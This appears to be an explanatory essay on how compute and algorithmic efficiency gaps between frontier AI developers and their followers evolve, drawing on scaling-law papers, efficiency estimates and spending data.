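**Success rate and task length.** METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, explain why this can grow quickly while accuracy barely changes. If a model gets each step right with probability p and cannot correct itself, it completes H steps with probability p^H. The longest task it can finish with success rate s is then:

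H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For s = 50%, a model with 99% accuracy per step can complete tasks of up to 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy can complete tasks of up to 693. A test of single steps would show a difference of 0.9 percentage points.

Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models a list of words with a number for each and asking them to keep a running total as new words arrived. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but the larger ones kept the total correct for many more turns. Accuracy per step fell as a model's earlier mistakes piled up in the conversation, whereas the formula assumes it stays constant. Models that reason before answering largely avoided this decline.

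Fogelson and colleagues apply the two measures to one stylised projection, in which the frontier model's time horizon doubles every seven months and the meek model follows the same path at 0.55 times the speed. Both start at the level of GPT-4 in March 2023. Their published constants give these results:

| Years after GPT-4 | Time horizon, frontier | Time horizon, meek | Success on one-hour tasks, frontier | Success on one-hour tasks, meek |
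|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes | 51% | 29% |
| 4 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 89% | 56% |
| 6 | 123 hours | 4.9 hours | 98% | 80% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 99.97% | 97% |

After ten years, somebody who only needs one-hour tasks done would hardly notice the difference between the models, but for somebody who wants to hand over whole projects, the difference would be larger than ever. The figures aren't forecasts, and the ten-year row extrapolates far beyond the data.

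**Win rate and playing strength.** In the Bradley-Terry model of contests, each player has a strength γ, and player i beats player j with probability γ_i / (γ_i + γ_j). Take two chess programs with strengths of 1,000 and 100,000 and a human with a strength of 1. The programs beat the human 99.9% and 99.999% of the time, which is the same for most purposes. Against each other, the stronger one wins 99% of games. In several board games researchers have found that strength grows as a power of training compute, so it is a mighty metric as long as play is far from perfect. The win rate against a fixed opponent is meek. (Rewards that go only to the top-ranked model fall outside this framework, because they depend on several developers' capabilities at once.)

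**Accuracy and orders of magnitude of error.** Suppose an answer has T tokens and the model gets each one right with probability e^(−L), where L is now only the reducible part of the loss. When the error rate ε is small, it is approximately L·T. Since L falls as a power of compute C, log(1/ε) rises linearly with log C. Halving the error rate takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute, or about 90 times for α = 0.155. A leader with 90 times the follower's effective compute might therefore make errors on 0.5% of questions when the follower makes them on 1%, and later on 0.005% when the follower is at 0.01%. The difference in accuracy has fallen from 0.5 to 0.005 percentage points, but the leader still makes half as many mistakes as the follower, which a company processing millions of documents might well pay for.

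Whether a metric is meek also depends on what kind of compute is growing. Fogelson and colleagues note that in board games, playing strength levels off when a program only gets more time per move, but that strength measured on the same scale does not level off as training compute grows, within the range researchers have studied.

### A constant gap on different scales

Most followers are not meek in the sense of Gundlach and colleagues, because their budgets grow too. If the leader's and follower's budgets grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant, and so does the gap between leader and follower on a metric that grows with log C.

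The capability scale of Ho and colleagues is of this type. They model capability within a family trained by the same method as C_m = k·ln F + b, where F is training compute and b reflects the quality of the algorithms. Their average k is 0.168. If the leader has r times the follower's compute and both use equally good algorithms, b and the follower's compute cancel, and the gap is k·ln r. A tenfold compute advantage therefore gives a gap of 0.39 units, however large both budgets become. For comparison, GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart on the same scale.

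The frontier has risen by about 0.55 units a year, so 0.39 units is a little over eight months of progress. That is close to the ten months that the lag formula gives for a tenfold gap when both budgets grow. The agreement is loose because k ranges from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three families of Llama models that Ho and colleagues used, so the first estimate could be anywhere from six to ten months.

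This constant gap in capability, which comes from a fixed ratio of budgets, can appear as a closing gap in test scores and a widening gap in hours of work. On a benchmark with an S-shaped curve of slope 5 (chosen here for illustration), the leader would be 45 percentage points ahead when the two models score 72% and 28%, on either side of the middle. When the leader reaches 99%, the follower is at 93%, and when the leader reaches 99.9%, the follower is at 99.3%. Ho and colleagues also fit a relation between their scale and METR's time horizons, under which a 0.39-unit advantage corresponds to tasks about four times as long. If the follower can do one-hour tasks, the difference is three hours, and if it can do 100-hour tasks, the difference is 300 hours.

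Recent measurements in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) don't fit this pattern neatly. The paper studied LM Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The site's Elo ratings are logarithms of Bradley-Terry strength and have no maximum. Yet between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model fell by 53%, and the gap between the leader and the fiftieth fell by 66%.

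A mathematical limit on scores can't explain this narrowing, but a practical ceiling might, if voters can no longer tell which answer is better. More models are also ranked now, which alone would bring fiftieth place closer to the top. However, Raman and colleagues found that the number of separate developers within 100 points of the leader had also risen 2.4-fold.

They offer a further explanation, in which the gap vanishes when returns to investment diminish towards zero and developers also keep improving most where they are furthest behind. In their data, a developer that was 10 points further behind the leader in a category gained about 4.8 more points there with its next releases. They don't claim to have shown what causes the convergence, and they stress that competition doesn't guarantee it. Since a developer's rank doesn't measure its budget, the result also provides little evidence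 about a developer whose spending stays fixed.

### Reinforcement learning

Gundlach and colleagues attribute convergence to the limits of human text. Models of every size learn to predict the same text, which requires a limited set of abilities. The researchers are less sure whether convergence will extend to models that learn from problems they solve themselves or from data that other models produce. Much recent progress comes from such methods, especially reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct solutions.

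Reinforcement learning has diminishing returns too. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring them. They trained models on mathematics problems, tested them on 1,000 problems they had held back, and found that the share of correct solutions R followed an S-shaped curve in log compute:

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

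R₀ is the starting score, A is the level at which the curve flattens, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B is the steepness. In the largest run, which used 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half predicted the second half well.

The maximum on R supports the meek models argument only if both developers are on the same curve, because the proof that bounded metrics converge requires this. The ceiling A depended on the training method. For instance, computing the model's final layer with higher numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger models also had higher ceilings. If the leader's method has a ceiling of 0.61 and the follower's has one of 0.52, the gap settles at nine percentage points and no amount of compute closes it. The follower would have to learn the better method, which may be hard to recognise, because Khatri and colleagues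 found that some methods that look superior in small runs fall behind in large ones.

The ceiling is also hard to locate. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler law, in which performance rises in proportion to log compute without flattening. Both fitted the data almost perfectly. If one developer keeps using a fixed multiple of another's compute, the performance gap between them stays constant under the simpler law but closes under the S-shaped curve. Runs that end before the plateau therefore can't show whether the gap will close. The simpler law must eventually fail for a score with a maximum of 100%, but reaching that point may cost more than most developers can afford.

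Reinforcement learning does not remove a leader's earlier advantage either. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that a model's loss before reinforcement learning strongly predicts its performance afterwards, and that this relation becomes more regular with more reinforcement learning. A small remaining difference in loss could therefore matter for problem solving.

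Followers have probably benefited from how little compute reinforcement learning needed at first. Khatri and colleagues note that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of it for R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, or 3.75% of the compute used for the model's earlier training. At that scale a large compute budget gave little advantage, which may partly explain why R1 followed o1 so quickly.

This phase can't last if leaders keep scaling up. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* points out that tenfold increases every few months, like the one from o1 to o3, would soon use up the available training compute. Growth would then have to slow to the overall rate of about fourfold a year. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* finds that the returns are also poor, since in OpenAI's reasoning models it typically took 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from using 100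 times more compute per answer. If Ord is right, further gains will depend increasingly on the cost of running models, which the argument about training budgets doesn't cover.

### How long convergence takes, and who keeps paying

A theorem about the limit as t goes to infinity doesn't show when the gap will close. Fogelson and colleagues stress that gaps on meek metrics first rise and then fall, and that leaders may pull away for a long time before the gap narrows. In the loss equation, the gap takes about nine years from the start to fall to half its peak when α = 0.155, and about 25 years when α = 0.057. A government or company with a ten-year plan could therefore see the gap only widen, even though it eventually closes.

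The leader's spending can't keep growing 3.57-fold a year for that long, and actual spending is already high enough for this limit to matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the compute cost of a current frontier training run at about $500 million and gives a projection of $1–10 billion for the next generation. It warns that companies may cut back sharply if revenue disappoints.

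A slowdown in investment would not preserve the leader's advantage in loss. If the leader's budget stopped growing after year five, the gap in year ten would be 0.06 instead of 0.09. Gundlach and colleagues likewise find that such changes in investment make little difference. The slowdown matters more on a scale like that of Ho and colleagues, where the leader's advantage over a developer with a fixed budget widens by 0.21 units a year until the leader's budget stops growing, then stays constant. After five years of growth, the advantage would remain at about 1.07 units, roughly the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

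Fogelson and colleagues show that if both developers' compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, the same metrics are meek, although convergence takes longer. Growth slower than that could change the result for unbounded metrics.

The most important assumption for the follower is that its own effective compute keeps growing. At 3.92-fold a year, its distance from the irreducible loss halves every 3.3 years. If leaders kept all new algorithms to themselves and the follower had only the 1.4-fold annual gain from cheaper hardware, halving that distance would take about 13 years.

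## How fast training efficiency rises, and at which budgets

The follower's waits calculated so far are based on assumed yearly gains of 1.4-fold from hardware and 2.8-fold from algorithms. Published estimates of the hardware rate agree fairly well, but estimates of the algorithmic rate range from under 2-fold to 60-fold a year, partly because researchers have measured different things.

### Hardware

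Compute per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026). From Nvidia's P100 to its GB300, it rose 37-fold in roughly nine years, which is also 1.5-fold a year. Both figures are averages over long periods, so a slowdown in the last year or two would not show up in either.

It makes little difference whether hardware improves 1.4-fold or 1.5-fold a year. If algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, the higher hardware rate lets a follower make up for a tenfold budget gap only about a month sooner. Hardware alone would take around six years to do this, so most of a follower's progress must come from better methods and data.

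Frontier developers also gain effective compute by raising their budgets. *From AGI to ASI* multiplies the hardware rate by 2.5 for yearly growth in investment and by 3 for better algorithms, then rounds the result down to a tenfold yearly increase in effective compute. In the meek models argument, the leader's effective compute grows somewhat faster, at 14-fold a year.

### From AlexNet to language models

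The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to fix a target and track the least compute needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown did this in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), using the accuracy of AlexNet, the network whose success at recognising images in 2012 drew many researchers to deep learning. By 2019 the most efficient design could reach that accuracy with 44 times less training compute than AlexNet. The compute needed had halved every 16 months, so efficiency had risen about 1.7-fold a year.

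The saving came partly from making fewer passes through the training images and partly from using fewer operations per image. The saving from fewer passes depends on how many unnecessary passes the baseline, AlexNet, made. Hernandez and Brown calculate that if AlexNet's developers had stopped training after 62 passes, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, fitted a statistical model to data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023, relating their performance to their number of parameters, amount of training data and date. When a later language model needed fewer parameters or less data to predict text as well as an earlier one, the researchers attributed the difference to algorithmic progress. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months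 (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), which is a 2.7-fold fall each year (1.8 to 6.4) and compounds to roughly 22,000-fold over the period.

Ho has since criticized the estimate, pointing out for Epoch AI in February 2026 that the statistical model assumes all labs have equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. If the labs with the most compute also tend to have the best methods, the fit can fail to separate their effects. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that progress might for this reason be as much as nine times slower than the paper found. With updated data, the 95% interval for the yearly rate has widened to between 1.5 and 64.

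Newer estimates are mostly higher. Using their main method, Ho and colleagues, who built the common capability scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold per year, with a range from twofold to 50-fold. They also looked directly for models that matched an earlier frontier model with less compute, and found yearly reductions from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. Models trained with the same amount of compute gained a median of 0.4 capability units a year.

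These last two medians are the algorithmic parts of the access effect and the performance effect, which researchers have rarely measured side by side. The two medians agree well. On Ho and colleagues' scale, gaining 0.4 units without better methods would take about eleven times as much compute. However, Ho and colleagues had few data points and call this direct method "quite unreliable".

Epoch AI estimates a lower rate, between twofold and fivefold a year, from a single comparison. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 had five years earlier, but it scores far better on MMLU.

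### Catching up and moving the frontier

In December 2025 Aaron Scher looked only at recent models and got much higher numbers. Scher estimated how quickly the compute needed to match a given score on the Artificial Analysis index had fallen since 2023. For each of several score levels, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median line fell 16-fold a year. A mean that gave more weight to the levels with better data was about 60-fold, the top of the range that *The Closing Window* quotes. Epoch AI records Scher's own expectation as 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

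With only a few models on each line, the method can produce absurd results. One of Scher's lines falls 30,000-fold a year. In an example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold gain per month, or 244 million-fold per year.

One critic objected that the result depended on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, making later models look efficient by comparison. Scher repeated the calculation without the two models. The weighted mean dropped to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the objection. The critic also argued that a method whose results vary this much can't be reliable. Scher agreed that no particular number deserved much confidence, but replied that even the lower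 results were mostly above the commonly quoted threefold rate. Despite their disagreement about the method, the two made fairly similar forecasts for the following year, with the critic expecting a 13-fold fall and Scher a 20-fold one.

Two other problems probably inflate the estimate. Newer models may be better tuned to the tests, and many of them reason at length before answering, which replaces some training compute with compute at the time of use. As a check, Scher compared two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with an eleventh of the training compute but wrote about seven times as much text to complete the tests. Scher considers running costs small enough to ignore when asking whether someone can do a dangerous thing at all. They matter more to a company that answers millions of queries.

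Even a correct estimate of this kind wouldn't show how fast better methods advance the frontier. Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability already reached. Frontier progress is the yearly gain that better methods bring to the developer with the most compute. The two rates are the same in the model of Pilz and colleagues, which places all developers on a single curve that shifts for everyone at once. In practice, the rates can differ because a follower knows that the goal is achievable and may be able to train on the leader's outputs. Epoch AI notes that this kind of distillation makes existing capabilities cheaper but doesn't increase what the largest training runs can achieve.

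Progress in training efficiency is also harder to observe at the frontier than at smaller budgets. To measure it, we would need to know what GPT-4's methods would have achieved with ten times the compute, and nobody outside OpenAI can run that experiment. Efficiency could even be rising faster at the frontier, if new methods save more compute in large runs than in small ones.

The follower's wait depends on the catch-up rate. The table shows how long a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would wait under each estimate, if both budgets stay constant and hardware improves 1.4-fold a year.

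| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute | Wait for a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 2.7 years |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.7 years |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | Mostly pre-training | 6-fold | 1.1 years |
| Anson Ho's guess | All training compute | 10-fold | 10 months |
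| Scher, median | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16-fold | 9 months |
| Scher, weighted mean | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 60-fold | 6 months |

Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Anson Ho's tenfold guess also includes the later stages. Its 80% interval runs from 2 to 50, and Ho says the guess might be different on another day. This uncertainty also matters for questions other than competition. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI progress could keep accelerating by itself with a fixed stock of chips, and finds that the rate of efficiency progress contributes more uncertainty than all other inputs combined.

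Ho also doubts that a stream of new algorithms can explain the high rates. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so if efficiency rose tenfold a year, it should have been about a million times as efficient. The two designs don't seem different enough to account for such a large gain. Better data may explain much of the gap, and a few old inventions may also save more compute as training runs get larger.

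### Where the 22,000-fold gain came from

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to rebuild the 22,000-fold gain from its parts. (The team includes all three authors of the meek models paper.) They compare an old training method A with a new one A′ through a compute-equivalent gain function f(C):

performance of A′ with compute C / f(C) = performance of A with compute C

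If f(C) is 3 for every C, the new method needs a third of the compute in both small and large runs, and all developers gain equally. If f(C) rises with C, the new method is a scale-dependent advance, and a single number can't describe how much compute it saves.

The first experiments were ablations, which remove or replace one component at a time to measure its effect. They started from a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced its modern parts with older ones. Rotary encoding, which tells the model where each token is in the text, reduced the training compute needed by a factor of 1.44 compared with the original encoding method. A better activation function, the nonlinear step inside each layer, reduced it by a factor of 1.17. The modern optimiser, the rule for updating the parameters, reduced it by a factor of 1.67 compared with a simpler one. Changing the learning rate schedule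 made almost no difference.

The components also saved less in combination than their separate results suggested. Multiplying the individual gains since the LSTM, the standard language network before the transformer, gives a factor of 21.7. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the complete modern transformer with the LSTM at the same loss, the gain was a factor of 7.9. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would probably run worse there than in a Model T, so the test exaggerates how much engines alone have improved.

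They then add other papers' estimates for three improvements they did not test: better datasets (at most 3-fold), better ways of splitting text into tokens (about 1.6-fold), and mixture-of-experts designs, in which each token passes through only part of the network (about 2-fold). The total is about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

To find it, they trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size and fitted a scaling law to each. With the irreducible loss set at 1.9, the exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer. Ten times more compute therefore reduces the loss above 1.9 by 14% for an LSTM and 19% for a transformer, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss 3.4 above the irreducible level, and 29 times less to reach 2.5 above it. A transformer without the later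 improvements had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one's, so those improvements seem to save about the same proportion of compute at every scale.

Given these exponents, switching from LSTMs to transformers widens the gap between developers with different amounts of compute. Training a transformer with C operations is about as effective as training an LSTM with C^1.39 operations, up to a constant factor. If a leader has 100 times the follower's compute and both switch to transformers, the gap becomes equivalent to about a 600-fold difference in LSTM training compute. Tucker's general form includes this case, but the effect here is much stronger than in the d^1.1 example. The leader's distance from the loss floor was 27% smaller than the follower's with LSTMs and is 35% smaller with transformers.

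The other scale-dependent advance was a correction to how developers divide compute between parameters and training text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI, led by Jared Kaplan, recommended spending most additional compute on more parameters and relatively little on more text. Two years later DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the gain without running an experiment, by taking the Chinchilla scaling law as correct and calculating how much compute a developer wastes by following Kaplan's advice. By their formula, the correction saves a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about 7 at 10²³, so it matters mainly to large developers.

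At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues' figure for a notable model in 2023, the LSTM-to-transformer switch accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. Together they multiply to about 3,360. Dividing the credit by logarithms, as is natural for factors that multiply, gives the first two advances, which depend on scale, 88% of the reconstructed gain. The original 22,000 is larger by a factor of 6.5, which they attribute to better data, tokenisation, many small innovations or errors in their own exponents.

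Some apparent progress over time may therefore be the result of larger budgets. If developers made no further discoveries and simply trained larger mixture-of-experts transformers every year, their training efficiency would appear to grow by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but the saving over ordinary transformers would stay at a factor of two. A follower that already uses transformers would therefore gain nothing from the 63% growth unless its own training runs grew too.

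### How far the result can be trusted

The largest model in these scaling runs had 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight older Nvidia chips. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure extrapolates by about five orders of magnitude in compute. Ho calls this extrapolation heroic on Epoch AI, which also reports earlier results from the same project showing an efficiency gain of more than 20,000-fold at around 10²³ FLOP.

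Small errors in the exponents have large effects when extrapolated that far. If the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger, and the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP stays the same, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. The two scale-dependent advances still account for most of the gain in each case. The effect of uneven research effort is harder to quantify. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and never made the same effort for LSTMs, so a well-tuned large LSTM might perform better than the fitted line predicts.

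"Small scale" in the paper also means far less compute than a small developer can buy. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that methods have improved only about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to a decade of better hardware. But 10¹⁶ FLOP costs ten cents at the price the meek models paper assumes. For that paper's $1,000 developer, who has 10²⁰ FLOP, the fitted exponents imply a gain of nearly 700-fold. That is a fifth of the gain at the 2023 level, but over eleven years it averages 1.8-fold a year, compared with 2.1-fold at the 2023 level. A 130-fold difference in compute therefore made a noticeable but fairly modest difference to the average rate of progress.

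For a follower today, when the efficiency gains occurred matters more than their average rate. Most of the gain came from the transformer, which was introduced in 2017 and is already available to everyone. In the reconstruction, developers who had already adopted it and balanced parameters and data correctly gained only the remaining factor of 2.6.

Experiments on later data and methods suggest faster progress than that. In *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han paired published model recipes with public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data raised training efficiency 12-fold and better model recipes raised it 3.7-fold. Together they raised it 1.57-fold a year (error range 1.49 to 1.65), or about 15-fold over six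 years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, so the gains overlap, much as those of the components in the ablations did.

Patel and Han suspect that their data gains would be smaller in large models. A small model has to use its limited capacity on good text, whereas a large one can absorb a lot of mediocre text and still learn what is useful. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites a study in which filtering the training data helped at low compute, helped less as compute grew, and eventually did harm. If that holds generally, better filtering is a scale-dependent advance in reverse, because it helps followers more than leaders.

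Other evidence favours the large developers. Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts designs as a constant factor of two, but Forethought points to two studies in which the saving grows with compute. The studies give incompatible estimates of its size, one sevenfold at 10²² FLOP and the other twentyfold at 10²⁰. Patel and Han add that much of the work on model design stopped very large training runs from breaking down or running out of memory, and was never meant to save operations. A developer who can't afford such a run has no use for that work.

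Reinforcement learning is harder to assess. Forethought thinks its benefits probably also grow with scale, since a model has to solve some problems before it can learn from rewards, but finds no conclusive evidence.

### Whether algorithms have to favour scale

The past bias towards large runs may reflect what researchers were looking for. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, make this point in an appendix to a paper about whether AI research can speed itself up. They contrast two simple models, where A is the quality of the available algorithms and T is training compute:

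capability = A·T

capability = min(A, T)·T

In the first model, better algorithms raise everyone's capability in proportion, while in the second they help only those with enough compute to use them. Suppose a follower has T = 1, a leader has T = 100, and A rises from 1 to 100. In the first model, both become a hundred times as capable. In the second, the leader's capability still rises from 100 to 10,000, but the follower's stays at 1.

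Cunningham and colleagues say the Origin paper conclusively refutes the first model, which seems too strong a claim for experiments on models this small. They also give a reason why the past bias may not last. Developers were increasing their compute, so they looked for algorithms that would work well with more of it. A field with a fixed supply of compute would have had little reason to look for such algorithms and no means of testing them. It might instead have found ways to get more out of small runs, as academic groups do to some extent today. Economists use the term "directed technical change" for innovation that follows incentives in this way.

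Some evidence suggests that effort aimed at small runs makes them more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which they attribute to algorithmic progress. This is about 2.5-fold a year at a small, fixed target. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed nothing to the gain, because GPT-2 was already a transformer. However, the figure measures training time rather than operations, so part of the gain could come from code that uses the chips more fully.

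Followers can take less comfort from this argument than it first appears, because the largest developers pay for much of the research and have the most reason to direct it towards their own scale. Small developers are also likely to overlook an algorithm that helps only in large runs, because small experiments can rank methods wrongly, as Khatri and colleagues found.

### Unequal gains and the follower's wait

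The lag formula assumes that an advance brings equal gains at every budget. A scale-dependent advance violates this assumption, and at first it helps followers. The transformer reduced the compute needed to match a good LSTM by a larger proportion than the compute needed to match a poor one, which helped followers overtake the best older models. Once leaders had also switched, followers had to match larger transformers, and the earlier saving didn't help them do that.

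From then on, the wait depends on how quickly efficiency improves at the follower's own scale. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the Origin results as efficiency gains of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. With hardware improving 1.4-fold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would wait 3.1 years at the lower rate and 1.8 years at the higher one. At Patel and Han's 1.57-fold rate, the wait would be 2.9 years.

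Scher's median, by contrast, implies a wait of nine months. The difference is large, but the estimates describe followers in different situations. The controlled experiments cover pre-training on public text and leave out reasoning, later training stages and anything learned from a stronger model's outputs. Scher's data include all of these, along with any tuning to the tests. The longer wait implied by the experiments is therefore the better guide for a follower that has only public pre-training methods and data. Nine months is the better guide for one that can also copy from the leader and needs only to match its test scores.

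## What keeps the largest spenders ahead

Most of the waits so far were calculated on the assumption that the leader differs from its followers only in having more money. The largest spenders can lengthen those waits by raising their budgets faster than anyone else, keeping better methods secret, and using their own models for research.

### Budgets and their growth

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Robi Rahman and David Owen of Epoch AI that the compute used in notable training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Because hardware became cheaper, this implies that spending on these runs grew more slowly, about 2.9- to 3.6-fold a year. The 3.57-fold rate used earlier is at the upper end of that range. Epoch AI's figures for 2023 and the third quarter of 2026 imply that Anthropic's spending grew faster, at 4.3-fold a year, although this includes the cost of running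 models for customers.

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. If the two Chinese companies' total splits in proportion to their research budgets, Anthropic outspent Z.ai at least 16-fold and MiniMax at least 25-fold. The lag formula then gives a wait of 13 to 15 months if all budgets grow 3.57-fold a year, and two years or slightly more if budgets stay constant. The gap in training spending alone may be narrower, since Anthropic spends part of its compute budget on serving customers.

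It is less clear whether the gap is widening. The difference in training compute between the best American and Chinese models has grown, though not dramatically, and Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the gap in total compute has stayed about the same. Training compute is an imperfect guide here because the best models don't always have the largest training runs.

Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years. American cloud companies are building data centres on a larger scale than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program at their peaks, and single sites will soon cost tens of billions of dollars. Export controls restrict which chips Chinese developers can buy, and China's own chip industry is behind. Chinese companies can still smuggle chips or rent them through the cloud, though, and their domestic supply may eventually catch up.

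Several things could stop the leaders' budgets from growing, including the supply of chips. The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs has grown. The largest runs can keep growing faster than total capacity for a while by taking a larger share of it, but if they grow 4.5-fold a year, that share rises almost fivefold in five years. Money is another limit, since at recent growth rates a single run would cost over $100 billion within five years.

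AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, roughly keeping pace with such spending. But Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investors still provide most of the money, based on what they expect the companies to earn later. They also cite *The Economist*'s count of at least 20 American data centre projects that local opposition stopped in the first three months of 2026. The cancelled projects were worth $85 billion over three years.

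If budgets stopped growing everywhere, followers would lag the leader by longer. The lag from a tenfold gap would rise from about 10 months to 1.7 years, because growth in the follower's own budget would no longer help it catch up. If only the leader's budget stopped growing, a follower that kept raising its own 3.2-fold a year would close a 16-fold gap in about two and a half years. A worldwide chip shortage would probably resemble the first case, or be worse for followers, since the largest buyers can outbid them. Opposition to data centres in the United States would mostly affect the leaders.

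### What secret methods are worth

Developers with large budgets can also learn more, because testing whether a new method still works in large runs often takes a lot of compute. The leading companies also pay their staff more. Epoch AI estimates that a junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, although Epoch AI concedes that these inventions may not have needed much compute.

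If the leader keeps an invention secret, it works like extra compute that the follower doesn't have. Suppose that the leader's private methods make each operation M times as effective. The follower then has to make up for M as well as for the difference in budgets:

τ = ln(M·B_L / B_F) / ln g

With g = 3.92 and a tenfold difference in budgets, private methods worth a factor of three lengthen the follower's wait from 1.7 to 2.5 years. The extra ten months disappear once the follower learns the methods.

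Anthropic evidently believes it has knowledge worth protecting. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid giving rivals secrets that might speed up their work.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much such methods contribute. They collected 809 language models that developers released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro. They then fitted this equation:

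ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β·log₁₀ C + δ_t + ν_j + ε

Here y is the score corrected for guessing, and the left-hand side is its log-odds, which have no maximum. C is training compute. The models are divided into three periods, and δ_t, which is the same for all models from one period, measures progress shared by the whole field. ν_j is the same for all models from one developer, so it measures how much better or worse that developer does than others with the same compute. ε is the remainder, which is specific to each model.

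Separating developers in this way answers part of Anson Ho's criticism of the earlier estimates, which assumed that all labs had equally good methods. But ν_j doesn't change over time, so if a company discovers a better method halfway through the period, part of the effect ends up in ε.

The estimated β is 0.79, so ten times more compute would raise a model's score from 50% to 69%. An effect of size δ is equivalent to multiplying compute by M = 10^(δ/β). Shared progress between the first and last periods is 0.69, so a model from the first period would have needed about 10^(0.69/0.79) ≈ 7.5 times more compute to match one from the last.

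Differences between developers are larger. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, Microsoft about 60 times, and Nvidia, the highest, about 61 times. Among the major developers, the largest difference is about 27-fold, between Nvidia and DeepSeek. Even among models from the same developer, one at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, after allowing for time and compute.

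Mertens and colleagues then use the equation to explain why the best score rose, from 30.2% for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 84.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and why the compute needed to score at least 15% fell. Among major developers, the smallest training run that reached 15% fell from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 FLOP for Nvidia's Minitron 4B, a 50-fold reduction. With small developers included, the reduction is close to 8,000-fold.

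| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model | Smallest model scoring at least 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| The developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Specific to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
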